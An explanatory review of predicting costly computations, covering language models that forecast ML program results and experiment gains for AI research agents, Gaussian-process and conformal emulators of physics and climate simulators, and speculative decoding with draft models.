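Forecasting a training run's result from its first fifth still uses a fifth of the run's compute. Predicting the result from the code alone, before the run starts, would use far less, because it takes only one call to a language model. The saving matters most for AI research agents, which write, run and revise machine-learning programs on their own and can propose experiments much faster than they can run them.

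### Predicting what the program will print

In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to predict the output of such programs. They trained it on 497,056 programs that agents had written for 17 Kaggle competitions (public machine-learning contests), and on a log of each run. The competition tasks include identifying a dog's breed from a photograph and predicting the fare of a taxi ride.

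The model, also called MLE-World, reads a program's code, a list of the installed software, a summary of the data and the time limit. It then predicts what type of error, if any, will stop the program, what text the program will print, how it will score on validation data, and whether it will write a file of answers to submit. Much of the task is predicting failures, because 52% of the logged programs crashed and another 7% ran out of time.

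The test used 1,700 new programs. A language model judged whether the predicted text matched the real text. A match required the same cause for a crash, or a final score within 15% for a successful run. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Predictor | Printed text | Type of error, or none | Score within 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE-World | 77.9 | 86.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1 | 57.2 | 18.6 |
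| Copying the most similar logged program | 28.0 | 41.1 | 55.6 |
| Usual result for the competition | – | 34.2 | 55.2 |

DeepSeek was the better of the two prompted models, but it had no logs from these competitions to learn from. Predicting each competition's usual score gets 55% of the scores right, so more than half of MLE-World's lead in the last column could come from what it learned about the competitions. That knowledge can't explain its lead in predicting crashes, because a one-line difference in the code often changes the error. MLE-World identified all 161 programs with syntax errors, which are visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, predicting the printed text correctly for only 46% of them.

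All 17 competitions also appear in the training data, though the researchers removed near copies of the test programs. On three competitions outside MLE-World's training data, it got 53.3% of the printed text right, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek was slightly better at predicting the type of error (63.7% versus 60.3%).

### What the confidence score measures

MLE-World's confidence is the probability it gives to the most likely of 82 error types, one of which is "no error". If it predicts a successful run with 90% confidence, it gives the program a 90% chance of finishing without an error. The agent also relies on MLE-World's predicted score, but the confidence doesn't measure how likely that score is to be right.

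Ko and colleagues divided the test programs into five equal groups by confidence. The predicted error types, printed texts and scores were each correct more often in the groups with higher confidence. So confidence ranks the predictions in roughly the right order, but calibration also requires the average confidence in each group to match that group's accuracy. They don't compare the two or report a Brier score or ECE.

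MLE-World's data on possible confidence thresholds allow a partial check of its calibration. Among programs that it predicted, with at least 90% confidence, would succeed, the predicted score was off by more than 5% in 15.5% of cases. At most 84.5% of these scores were therefore right, so the confidence is too high if read as the probability that the score is right.

The confidence also separates right scores from wrong ones only weakly. Lowering the threshold from 90% to 50% raised the error rate from 15.5% to 17.8%, while the share of running time covered rose from 67.7% to 99.6%. If the number of programs covered rose in the same proportion, those with a confidence between 50% and 90% had an error rate of about 23%.

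### Deciding which programs to run

A confidence threshold can be useful even when the confidence is badly calibrated, if someone has measured the error rates above and below it. Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction wastes as much time as five runs. Running the program is then worthwhile whenever the prediction has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Given the error rates reported earlier, the agent should trust predictions with at least 90% confidence and run the program when confidence is 50–90%. But those rates come from familiar competitions, and on the three unseen ones MLE-World was wrong about the type of error almost three times as often.

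In the experiments by Ko and colleagues, the agent considers several candidate programs at each step and uses MLE-World's predictions to select or write one. It generally runs this program only if MLE-World's confidence is below a threshold, which is 50% for predicted successes and 56% or 83% for predicted failures, depending on the search method. Successful runs take a median of 115 seconds and failed runs take 3, so skipping a successful run saves more time. A failed run shows the agent the exact error to fix. Regardless of confidence, the agent always runs a program with a new best predicted score and never runs one that MLE-World expects to time out.

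Across five search methods, the thresholds reduced the time spent on real runs by 30–40%, from about 8 or 9 hours in a 12-hour trial to between 5 and 6. The average competition leaderboard position changed by −0.9 to +4.7 percentile points, and most of these changes were within the noise.

Skipping programs at random might have worked as well as using the confidence threshold. In a separate test with one search method, the agent ran half of the optional programs, chosen at random. It spent 5.54 hours on real runs and reached the 47.4th percentile. With the confidence threshold, it spent 4.49 hours and reached the 47.2nd. The researchers conclude that it matters which runs the agent skips, not just how many. But they tried only one random rate, and an agent that skipped more programs at random might also have needed only 4.5 hours without lowering its percentile.

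The predictions help mainly by filtering out programs that would fail. The researchers took 153 situations from past searches and generated four candidate programs in each. A randomly chosen candidate produced a valid submission 26% of the time. Choosing at random from only the candidates that MLE-World predicted would work raised this to 42%. Picking the one with the highest predicted score from that group, instead of a random one, added only 0.7 percentile points, with a standard error of 0.8. A 5% error in a predicted score is small compared with the range of scores, but it can easily reverse the order of two similar programs.

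MLE-World also needed 497,056 training runs. In eight-hour trials without it, the agent's runs took an average of 165 seconds. At that rate, the training runs would have taken about 23,000 hours. The confidence threshold saves about 3 hours per trial, so making up that time would take more than 7,000 trials. The method makes most sense for someone who already has logs of many runs.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

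Once a program works, the agent has to decide which change to try next. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can predict how much a change will help. Starting from middling solutions to eight Kaggle competitions, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed and implemented 288 changes. The researchers asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it while still looking reasonable.

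Five models then predicted the new score from the existing code, its score, a description of the change and the edited lines, without being told which changes were meant to worsen the score. Excluding failed runs and missing predictions left 269 changes. To compare competitions, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation for that competition. For example, one program predicts which requests for free pizza succeed. Adding a yes-or-no column for whether the giver's username is known improved its score by 2.75 standard deviations. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of 2.96, while Kimi K3 predicted a decline of 0.54.

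| Model | R² | Right direction | Slope of predicted on actual | Slope of actual on predicted (calculated below) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 | 0.62 |

R² is the share of the variation in actual changes that a straight-line fit to the predicted changes explains, so even the best model leaves about half of that variation unexplained. Accuracy also varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one dog-breed case, it predicted that a change would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

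About 43% of the proposed changes improved the score, so someone who always answered "worse" would have predicted the direction correctly about 57% of the time. The changes moved the score in the direction their proposers intended about 74% of the time, so the proposers were right more often than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. These percentages are calculated from the success rates in the study. Proposers have an advantage because they can choose changes whose effects they feel sure about.

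### Whether the models underestimate effects

Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate how much a change will affect the score. For each model, they fitted a line to predicted change against actual change, and every slope was below 1. For changes that improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average.

But a calibrated forecaster would also have a slope below 1. Suppose a forecaster can sort ideas into only two groups of equal size. In one group, half the ideas change the score by +3 and half by −1, for an average of +1. In the other, half change it by +1 and half by −3, for an average of −1. The forecaster's best prediction for each idea is its group's average. These predictions are right on average, but the forecaster predicts only +1 for the ideas that gain 3. The slope of predicted on actual changes is 0.2,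 because the forecaster can't tell which ideas will have the large effects.

Calibration concerns the opposite slope, that of actual changes on predicted changes. If the predictions are calibrated, ideas with a predicted change of +1 have an average actual change of +1, so the slope is 1, as it is in the example.

The study doesn't report the slope of actual on predicted changes, but we can calculate it from the figures it does report, because that slope multiplied by the slope of predicted on actual changes equals R². For Opus 5.5 it is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.80, and for Kimi K3 it is 0.13/0.21, or about 0.62. When Opus 5.5 predicts a change one standard deviation larger, the actual change is on average only 0.80 standard deviations larger. So the predictions are too extreme, which is the opposite of what the study concludes.

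If a forecaster is calibrated, regressing its predicted changes on the actual changes gives a slope equal to its R². Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49 but a slope of 0.61 on the study's graph, which is too steep for a calibrated forecaster.

Noise in the training runs strengthens this conclusion. The researchers ran each change only once, so some of the measured effects are partly luck. This random error flattens the line in the study's graph, but on average it doesn't affect the slope of actual on predicted changes. With 269 ideas, the standard error of that slope is about 0.05 for Opus 5.5 and 0.10 for Kimi K3, though both figures are probably too small because some ideas build on others and a few effects are very large. The slope also depends on the mix of ideas, half of which were meant to do harm.

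The fix is to shrink the predictions, which for Opus 5.5 means multiplying them by about 0.8. If the predictions are right on average, this would lower the model's mean squared error by only about 5%, because most of the error comes from not knowing which ideas work. Shrinking also leaves the ranking of the ideas unchanged, and the ranking is all an agent needs to choose one of several ideas. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest achieves about 70% of the best idea's gain. But shrinking matters when the agent decides whether even the top idea is worth a training run, because that depends on the size of the expected gain.

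### Predictions that use earlier results

Researchers usually know how their previous experiments went. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models can use this knowledge. TasteVal measures how well models choose experiments in AI research, and each attempt at a task can use up to 40 hours on one H100 processor. For the prediction test, the models read descriptions of 1,173 experiments from these attempts instead of their code. Each time, they also saw the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores, and had to predict the next score.

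The error is the distance between the predicted and actual score, divided by the average change in score between consecutive earlier experiments. If scores typically change by 0.10 and a prediction is off by 0.04, the error is 0.4. Repeating the last score gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. Jaffe and Sherburn ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each with new random seeds, and estimated that even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211.

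They report that models have closed half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211, which puts their error at about 0.41. Measured from the stronger baseline, 0.561, the models have closed about 43% of the gap. Some of the remaining error may be impossible to remove, because the coding agent can implement the same description in different ways and 0.211 doesn't include that variation.

The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo. An S-shaped curve fitted to this trend closes 90% of the gap in October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. The curve assumes that the error will eventually fall to 0.211. The interval doesn't account for the chance that this assumption is wrong or that other tasks would show a different trend from the four tested.

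Results from other projects can help too. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments from nine settings, most of which involve training small language models. They asked Claude Opus 5 for the median gain of a new experiment, meaning the value that repeated runs would exceed half the time. They put records of past experiments in the model's prompt rather than training it for this task.

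In five settings, records from the same setting raised the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73, but reduced the average error in the predicted sizes of the gains by only 7%. In one setting, increasing Opus 5's reasoning from the lowest level to the highest raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest level raised it to 0.89.

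Records from other settings can also mislead a simple predictor. One method copied the gains of the most similar past experiments. It predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a network's weights, would reduce the loss of a small model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte. Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, but Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant increased its loss by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, predicted an increase of 0.035.

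A prediction by Opus 5 costs about $0.39, or 0.3% of the $127 that a typical experiment in the collection costs. The records of past runs included in the prompt cost much more to produce. For one small model, the 320 runs took about 5,700 hours of processor time, worth around $17,000 at the same prices. The records add little cost if the runs were needed anyway, but doing the runs only to improve predictions would be expensive.

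Wang and colleagues measure the ranking and the average error, but not calibration. If the predicted medians were calibrated, about half of the actual gains would be above them. Checking this would require no new experiments, but it would not test how well the model predicts the chance of an unusually large gain or loss. That test would require the model to give intervals or probabilities.

### Choosing experiments by their predicted gain

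Always picking the experiments with the highest predicted gains can make a predictor less reliable. If its predictions are too extreme, as in the study of 288 ideas, the top-ranked experiments will on average gain less than predicted. The problem gets worse when another model learns to propose whatever the predictor rates highly, because its proposals become less like the experiments used to check the predictions.

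Lin, Wang and colleagues measured this distribution shift in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026). They gave GPT-6 Sol the records of 100 past experiments and had it predict the gains of new proposals. They then trained another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to propose changes with high predicted gains. Early in training, GPT-6 Sol ranked two proposals correctly 72% of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 37%, which is worse than guessing.

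For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that one change to Nanochat's training algorithm would produce a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25, in units scaled to the task, but the change caused a loss of 1.46. The proposing model kept suggesting changes of this kind, and their share of its Nanochat proposals rose from 30% to 79%.

In another version, Lin and colleagues paused training several times, actually ran some of the highest-rated proposals, and added the results to GPT-6 Sol's records. The share of the harmful Nanochat change fell to 8%, and GPT-6 Sol still ordered 61% to 69% of pairs correctly. In tests on new tasks, the trained model's proposals improved the loss by an average of 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.011 when the researchers instead ran the same number of randomly chosen proposals. Real runs are especially informative for the highest-rated proposals, even when the predictor is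 confident about them, because training is about to reinforce those proposals.

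## Emulators of scientific simulations

Scientists and engineers worked around slow computations long before AI agents began proposing experiments. An aircraft designer may want to compare thousands of wing shapes, but simulating the airflow around just one can take hours. *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments* (Sacks, Welch and colleagues, 1989) describes the common solution, which is to fit an emulator to some carefully chosen runs of the simulator.

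A simulator usually gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, but Sacks and colleagues model the output as if a random process had produced it. The randomness represents logical uncertainty about the outputs for inputs that nobody has run, and it lets the emulator provide a measure of uncertainty with each prediction.

An emulator's errors in predicting a simulator are separate from the simulator's errors in describing nature. The target computation is the simulator, so an emulator's intervals can have perfect coverage even if the simulator describes the world poorly.

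### Gaussian-process prediction

The classic emulator is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the outputs at any set of inputs as jointly normal. Suppose that before any runs, each output has mean 0 and variance 1. A function called the *kernel* then gives the correlation between the outputs at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(d) = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is a length that the user has to choose or estimate. Nearby inputs have similar outputs, and distant ones are almost unrelated.

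Suppose ℓ = 1 and the simulator returned 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. We predict the output at x = 1 with a weighted sum of these two outputs, choosing the weights so that the prediction error is uncorrelated with both. Jointly normal quantities that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the two runs contain no further information about the error, and no other predictor based on them has a lower mean squared error.

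The correlation between the output at x = 1 and each run is k(1) = 0.607, and the correlation between the two runs is k(2) = 0.135. The weights must therefore satisfy

w₁ + 0.135w₂ = 0.607 and 0.135w₁ + w₂ = 0.607,

which gives 0.534 for both. The prediction is 0.534 × 0 + 0.534 × 1, or 0.53. The variance of the error is the prior variance minus the part that the runs explain, 1 − 2 × 0.534 × 0.607 = 0.352, so the standard deviation is 0.59. A 95% interval runs from −0.63 to 1.70.

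The same steps work for any number of runs. If K is the table of correlations between the runs, **k** the list of their correlations with the new output, and **y** the list of known outputs, then the prediction is **k**ᵀK⁻¹**y** and its variance is 1 − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**.

At x = 5, the correlation with the nearer run is only 0.011. The prediction is 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.9999, so the emulator has returned almost to the prior. This wide uncertainty is appropriate only if the prior is right about how large the outputs can get. For example, a simulator that returns x/2 matches both runs exactly but gives 2.5 at x = 5, outside the 95% interval of −1.95 to 1.97. Users often add a linear trend to the prior, which would fix this case but can give misleading predictions if the trend doesn't continue.

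### When the kernel is wrong

With ℓ = 2 instead of 1, the prediction at x = 1 rises only from 0.53 to 0.55, but the standard deviation falls from 0.59 to 0.17. If ℓ = 1 is right, the 95% interval from ℓ = 2 contains the simulator's output only 44% of the time. We can't determine from the two runs which length is right, because their outputs, 0 and 1, are only 1.06 times as likely under ℓ = 1 as under ℓ = 2.

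A single length also assumes that the simulator is equally smooth everywhere. Bastos and O'Hagan (2009), in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators*, point out that if the output changes quickly in one region and slowly in another, the intervals will be too narrow in the first region and too wide in the second. They propose a set of checks that use new simulator runs:

- Divide each error by the emulator's stated standard deviation. Many values above 2 in size mean that the intervals are too narrow. If the large values occur mostly close to the original runs, the length is probably too long.
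- Count how many outputs fall inside their intervals.
- Calculate the *Mahalanobis distance*, a sum of squared errors that allows for the correlations between them.

The last check can find problems that the others miss. Suppose an emulator gives the errors at two neighbouring inputs a correlation of 0.9, and its prediction is one standard deviation too high at one input and one standard deviation too low at the other. Neither error is unusual alone. But errors with that correlation should nearly always be similar, and the difference between these two is about 4.5 times its own standard deviation. The Mahalanobis distance is 20, compared with an expected value of about 2.

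Bastos and O'Hagan give an example with two inputs, using 20 runs to build the emulator and 25 to check it. Of the 25 checking outputs, 23 fell inside their 95% intervals, about as many as expected, but the Mahalanobis distance was 70, compared with an expected 25 and a standard deviation of 12. When they added the checking runs and five more to the data, the estimated correlation length for one input fell from 0.24 to 0.18, so the first emulator was too smooth. Someone who needed only individual predictions might not have noticed the problem, but the emulator would have been overconfident about differences between outputs at nearby inputs.

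### Combining cheap and expensive versions

Many simulators have a faster version with a coarser grid or simpler physics. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combine a few runs of the expensive version with more runs of cheaper ones, and illustrate this with two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. This is *multi-fidelity* modelling. The basic model is

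expensive(x) = ρ · cheap(x) + δ(x),

where ρ is a constant and the difference δ has its own Gaussian process. (Scaling laws also use cheap runs to predict an expensive one, but they extrapolate in the size of the run.)

In the earlier example, suppose ρ is 0.9 and δ has a variance of 0.19, so that the slow simulation's output still has a variance of 1. We run the fast version at x = 0, 1 and 2. Since we also have slow runs at 0 and 2, we know δ there, and only δ(1) remains uncertain. The earlier calculation applies to δ(1), except that we multiply the standard deviation by √0.19. The three fast runs therefore reduce the standard deviation at x = 1 from 0.59 to 0.26, without another slow run.

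The gain from combining the two versions depends on knowing how closely they agree, which requires running both on the same inputs. If the faster version omits an effect that matters only in some region of the input space, and nobody has run the slower version there, the combined emulator will be overconfident there.

### Conformal prediction

For simulators with very large outputs, such as weather maps, researchers now mostly use neural networks, which often give a best guess with no interval. *Conformal prediction* can add intervals to any emulator's predictions, much like those suggested earlier for estimates of random neural networks. It sorts the sizes of the emulator's errors on n simulator runs not used in training, from smallest to largest. For 90% intervals, q is the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, and the interval for each new input is the emulator's prediction plus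 or minus q.

With 99 calibration runs, q is the 90th smallest error. The guarantee requires the new case and the calibration cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is no larger than q if it takes one of the first 90 places, so the interval contains the simulator's output with a probability of 90%. This holds for any emulator, however inaccurate, but a bad emulator produces wide intervals.

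Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction*, tested conformal prediction on neural emulators of waves, fluids, plasmas and weather. One network predicted how a wave spreads. Its intervals came from *dropout*, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off. These intervals were meant to cover 90% of the simulator's values but covered only 4.45%. Rescaling them with conformal prediction raised the coverage to 90.30%.

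The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. With 30 calibration runs, about one set in twenty gives true coverage below roughly 80%. The 90% is also an average over inputs, so the intervals can cover too much in easy regions and too little in hard ones, just as a calibrated predictor can fail to be multicalibrated. *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates* (2026), on emulators for particle physics, warns that overall coverage can completely hide such local failures.

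Gopakumar and colleagues also calibrate each point of the output grid separately, and one of their weather models predicts more than 20 million values. Each value has a 90% chance of falling inside its interval, but the chance that all of them do can be almost zero. With 100 independent values, it would be 0.003%. A user who needs a 90% chance that all 100 fall inside their intervals could give each one a 99.9% interval, but these may be very wide.

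Wide intervals are especially wasteful when errors cancel. If an emulator overestimates the energies of two similar crystals by the same amount, the difference between them is exactly right, and many material properties depend on such differences. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (Fisher, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) uses a Gaussian process's predicted correlations to build joint regions for several energies of silicon crystals. At the same coverage, these regions are often smaller than those from methods that treat each energy separately.

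Calibration runs take simulator time. In *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification*, Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues (2025) avoid them by inserting the emulator's output into the physical equation and measuring how far the output is from satisfying that equation. The resulting guarantee applies to this measure, not to the difference between the emulator's output and the simulator's.

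### Plasma simulations

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine for nuclear fusion. The edge of its hot plasma can become unstable and release bursts of heat onto the walls, so designers use simulators to calculate how fast small disturbances grow. *ELMO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Gaussian-process emulator of one such simulator, BOUT++. BOUT++ takes about 21 minutes on 128 processor cores to calculate a full set of growth rates for one plasma. The emulator takes 20 milliseconds on one core, about 8 million times less computation. Building and testing the emulator required simulating 3,869 plasmas, which took about 173,000 core-hours, so it saves computation overall only after it replaces more than 3,869 further simulations.

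On test cases, the emulator explained 97–98% of the variation in the fastest growth rate, but its uncertainties were too small. With the simpler of two physics models, its 95.4% intervals covered 86.0% of the simulator's growth rates. With the more detailed model, its 95.4% intervals covered 73.6% and its 68.3% intervals covered 48.3%. If the errors were normal, these intervals would have to be about 1.8 and 1.5 times as wide, respectively, so no single factor would correct both. The intervals exclude the emulator's noise term, which may explain part of the shortfall. Li and colleagues recommend using these uncertainties only as a relative guide, for example to choose which plasma to simulate next.

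These tests used plasmas of the same shape as the training data. *A trust layer for fast pedestal-stability surrogates* (Vakhshouri, 2026) tested conformal prediction when the shape changes, using 38,879 simulated plasmas like those in JET, a large British tokamak. In the main test, the emulator, a group of five small neural networks, was trained on the 70% of plasmas with the least triangular cross-sections and predicted the growth rates of the other 30%. The target coverage was 90%.

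| Plasmas tested | Calibration runs | Coverage | Half-width of interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sample of all shapes | Random sample of all shapes | 89.9% | 0.016 |
| More triangular | Less triangular only | 85.3% | – |
| More triangular | 10 of the new shapes | 91.5% | 0.055 |
| More triangular | 30 of the new shapes | 90.3% | 0.026 |
| More triangular | 100 of the new shapes | 90.4% | 0.024 |

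Coverage fell less than Vakhshouri had predicted before the test, probably because all the plasmas belong to one family. The theorem gives average coverage of 90.9%, 90.3% and 90.1% for 10, 30 and 100 exchangeable runs with any emulator, so the coverage in the last three rows is not evidence that this emulator is good. With more runs, the intervals are narrower and their coverage varies less between calibration sets. Even with 30 runs, coverage was 82% or less for the worst 5% of calibration sets.

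Vakhshouri also tried giving more weight to calibration cases that resembled the new ones. For a milder change in shape, this raised coverage from 89.0% to 91.1%, although 7.7% of the intervals were infinitely wide. For the shapes in the table, 99.7% of the intervals were infinitely wide. Such intervals are correct but not useful, because the calibration data contained almost nothing comparable.

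Even without any change in shape, coverage varied from about 95% for stable and nearly stable plasmas to 78.4% for the most unstable ones, which a designer most needs to identify. Using a separate interval width for each range of predicted growth rates raised coverage for the most unstable plasmas to 88.4%. The intervals then had a half-width of 0.007 near the edge of stability and 0.023 for strongly unstable plasmas.

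### Knowing when to run the simulator

Vakhshouri's emulator of BOUT++ made a far larger error on a real JET plasma. The emulator, which was trained on other plasmas, predicted a growth rate of 0.11, but the simulator gave 1.81. On test runs similar to its training data, the emulator's 90% intervals had a half-width of about 0.05, so the error was more than 30 times that half-width.

A warning system flagged the JET plasma because the five networks' predictions for it differed 5.9 times as much as on any familiar test run. It also flagged the plasmas from the two other tokamaks missing from the training data, but none of the three plasmas that the emulator had trained on. Six cases are too few to estimate how often the warning system would fail.

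On the more triangular plasmas, disagreement between the networks flagged only 2% of cases. Of those, 92% did lie outside their intervals, but networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Vakhshouri added a second check that measures how far an input is from the training data. Together, the two checks sent 22.7% of cases to the simulator, and the intervals covered 92.5% of the rest.

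Intervals can also help decide when a simulation is necessary. In another test, Vakhshouri screened 42 sets of plasma conditions against a maximum growth rate. The program accepted a case if its whole interval was below the limit, rejected it if the whole interval was above, and otherwise called for a simulation. Depending on the limit, this classified 43–98% of cases without a simulation and made no mistakes. The emulator took 2 seconds, compared with about 12 hours to simulate all 42. But these conditions lay within the training range, where the intervals are reliable.

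### Unfamiliar molecules and climates

Chemists often calculate the energy of a group of atoms with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. Emulators of these calculations can now handle a wide range of materials. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) added three kinds of uncertainty estimate to two of these emulators. They measured the gap between stated and actual coverage, averaged over all confidence levels. This average is 0 for perfect calibration and at most 0.5.

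On familiar materials, the gap ranged from 0.005 to 0.105 after conformal calibration. When the methods predicted how strongly molecules stick to surfaces, without any DFT results from the new systems for recalibration, the average gap rose above 0.35 for some of them. A gap of 0.35 would occur if, for example, intervals at every level covered 30% as many cases as they should, so that 90% intervals covered only 27%.

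The uncertainties still gave some indication of which predictions were worst. On one set of molecules, their rank correlation with the errors reached 0.76. On others it was negative, meaning the emulator tended to report lower uncertainty where its errors were larger. Medium-sized organic molecules were the hardest, and the correlation remained negative on some of them even with the better emulator and more training data.

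*Jackknife-conformal uncertainty for linear ACE potentials* (2026) stresses that ranking errors correctly doesn't guarantee coverage. In its tests on silicon, one method's intervals covered 84% of the forces on atoms overall, but coverage ranged from 51% on one type of surface to 99% in other environments.

*MCMC Informed Neural Emulators for Uncertainty Quantification in Dynamical Systems* (2026) emulates the range of temperatures that FaIR, a simple climate model, produces for given emissions. The emulator's 90% intervals contained 90.04% of FaIR's temperatures. The emulator predicts the range in 0.0006 seconds, while calculating it from 5,000 samples takes about 20 seconds.

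Conditions absent from an emulator's training data are a harder test. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) describes 336 emulators of small-scale climate processes, each trained on one season in one region and tested on every season there. Across regions and types of model, errors were larger the more the test season differed from the training season. The study measured errors rather than coverage, but conformal intervals whose width was set using the training season would contain the true value less often as the errors grew.

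### Error against nature

An emulator's intervals can be calibrated for the simulator's output but still contain the true value too rarely, because the simulator has errors of its own. Suppose the simulator's error in predicting nature is typically twice the emulator's error in predicting the simulator, and the two errors are normal and independent. The emulator's 90% intervals then contain the true value only 54% of the time.

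*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (Kennedy and O'Hagan, 2001) sets out a way to include both errors. Kennedy and O'Hagan use "calibration" in a different sense, to mean fitting a simulator's unknown settings to observations. Even with the best settings, the simulator's output usually differs from the observations, so they estimate this difference as a function of the inputs and include its uncertainty in the prediction. One of their examples uses measurements from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia.

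Emulator studies usually leave this second error out. In *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026), coverage is the share of the simulator's outputs that fall inside the intervals. The intervals do not include errors in the simulator's physics or in reconstructing the plasma from measurements. Comparing two simulators gives some idea of how large such errors could be. Vakhshouri reports a growth rate of 0.294 from BOUT++ and 0.245 from another code, PB3D, for the same plasma under nearly the same physics. The difference of 0.049 is about the half-width of the BOUT++ emulator's 90% intervals.

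There are no observations of a much warmer climate, so *Fine-tuning Earth System Emulators for Accurate Extreme Precipitation Projections* (2026) tests an emulator of extreme rainfall against ten simulations of 2080–2100, when the simulated world is more than 4°C warmer than before industrialisation. This test can show whether the emulator still matches the simulator beyond the warming in its training data. The simulator's own error at 4°C is unknown, and estimating it from today's weather assumes that the error will stay the same as the climate warms.

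## Small language models predicting large ones

Companies that serve large language models often run a kind of emulator alongside them. A large model generates one token at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the network. When traffic is light, most of each pass is spent moving the model's weights from memory to the processor, so checking several tokens in one pass takes hardly longer than generating one. In *speculative decoding*, a small *draft model* proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) shows how to do this so that every possible output has exactly the same probability as under the large model alone.

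### The acceptance rule

Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they assign. Let p(x) be the large model's probability for token x and q(x) the draft model's. The draft model draws a token from q, and the checking program accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If the program rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probabilities proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

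Suppose the large model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the draft model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The program accepts every A or C the draft model proposes, and half of the Bs. The acceptance rate is therefore 0.5 + (0.4 × 0.5) + 0.1, or 0.8. The program always replaces a rejected B with A, so A appears 70% of the time, which matches the large model's probability.

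In general, the chance that the draft model proposes x and the program accepts it is q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)), which equals min(p(x), q(x)). Adding this up over all tokens gives the overlap of the two distributions:

acceptance rate = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

Each check also yields one token from the large model, either a replacement or an extra token at the end. If each drafted token is accepted independently with probability α, checking a draft of k tokens yields an average of 1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ tokens. With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens, the average is 3.36 tokens.

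This saves time but takes more arithmetic. The large model processes five positions to produce those 3.36 tokens, so it performs about 1.5 times as many operations per token as it would without a draft. Leviathan and colleagues still made an 11-billion-parameter model run two to three times as fast. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that an 80% acceptance rate lets a provider double its output from Llama 3.1 405B at the same cost per token.

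### Acceptance is not the same as a correct guess

The acceptance rate measures how close the draft model's probabilities are to the large model's, not how predictable the next token is. In the example, the acceptance rate is 80%, but if the two models drew their tokens independently, the tokens would match only 44% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the draft model had exactly the right probabilities, the program would accept every proposal, yet independent draws would still match only 54% of the time.

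The two are the same when the large model always picks its most likely token. In that case, the program accepts a drafted token only if it matches the large model's choice, as *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding* (2026) notes.

Zeng and Zanette (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Is Less Speculative Than You Think*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in drafting, one about the large model's probabilities and the other about the outcome of the random draw. If the computer generates the random numbers in advance and uses them to choose what to draft, only the first kind remains, and it is purely logical. With a 1-billion-parameter model drafting several alternative continuations for Llama 3.1 70B, this method raised the average yield on a varied set of prompts from 4.13 to 5.78 tokens per check, without retraining either model.

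### Acceptance by kind of text

In *DSpark*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three draft models for Qwen3-4B, all trained on the same data. Each draft model proposed seven tokens at a time and Qwen3-4B added one of its own, so each check could produce at most eight tokens. The table shows averages over three benchmarks for each kind of text.

| Draft model | Maths | Code | Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
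| Eagle3 | 4.56 | 3.87 | 2.40 |
| DFlash | 4.80 | 4.44 | 2.95 |
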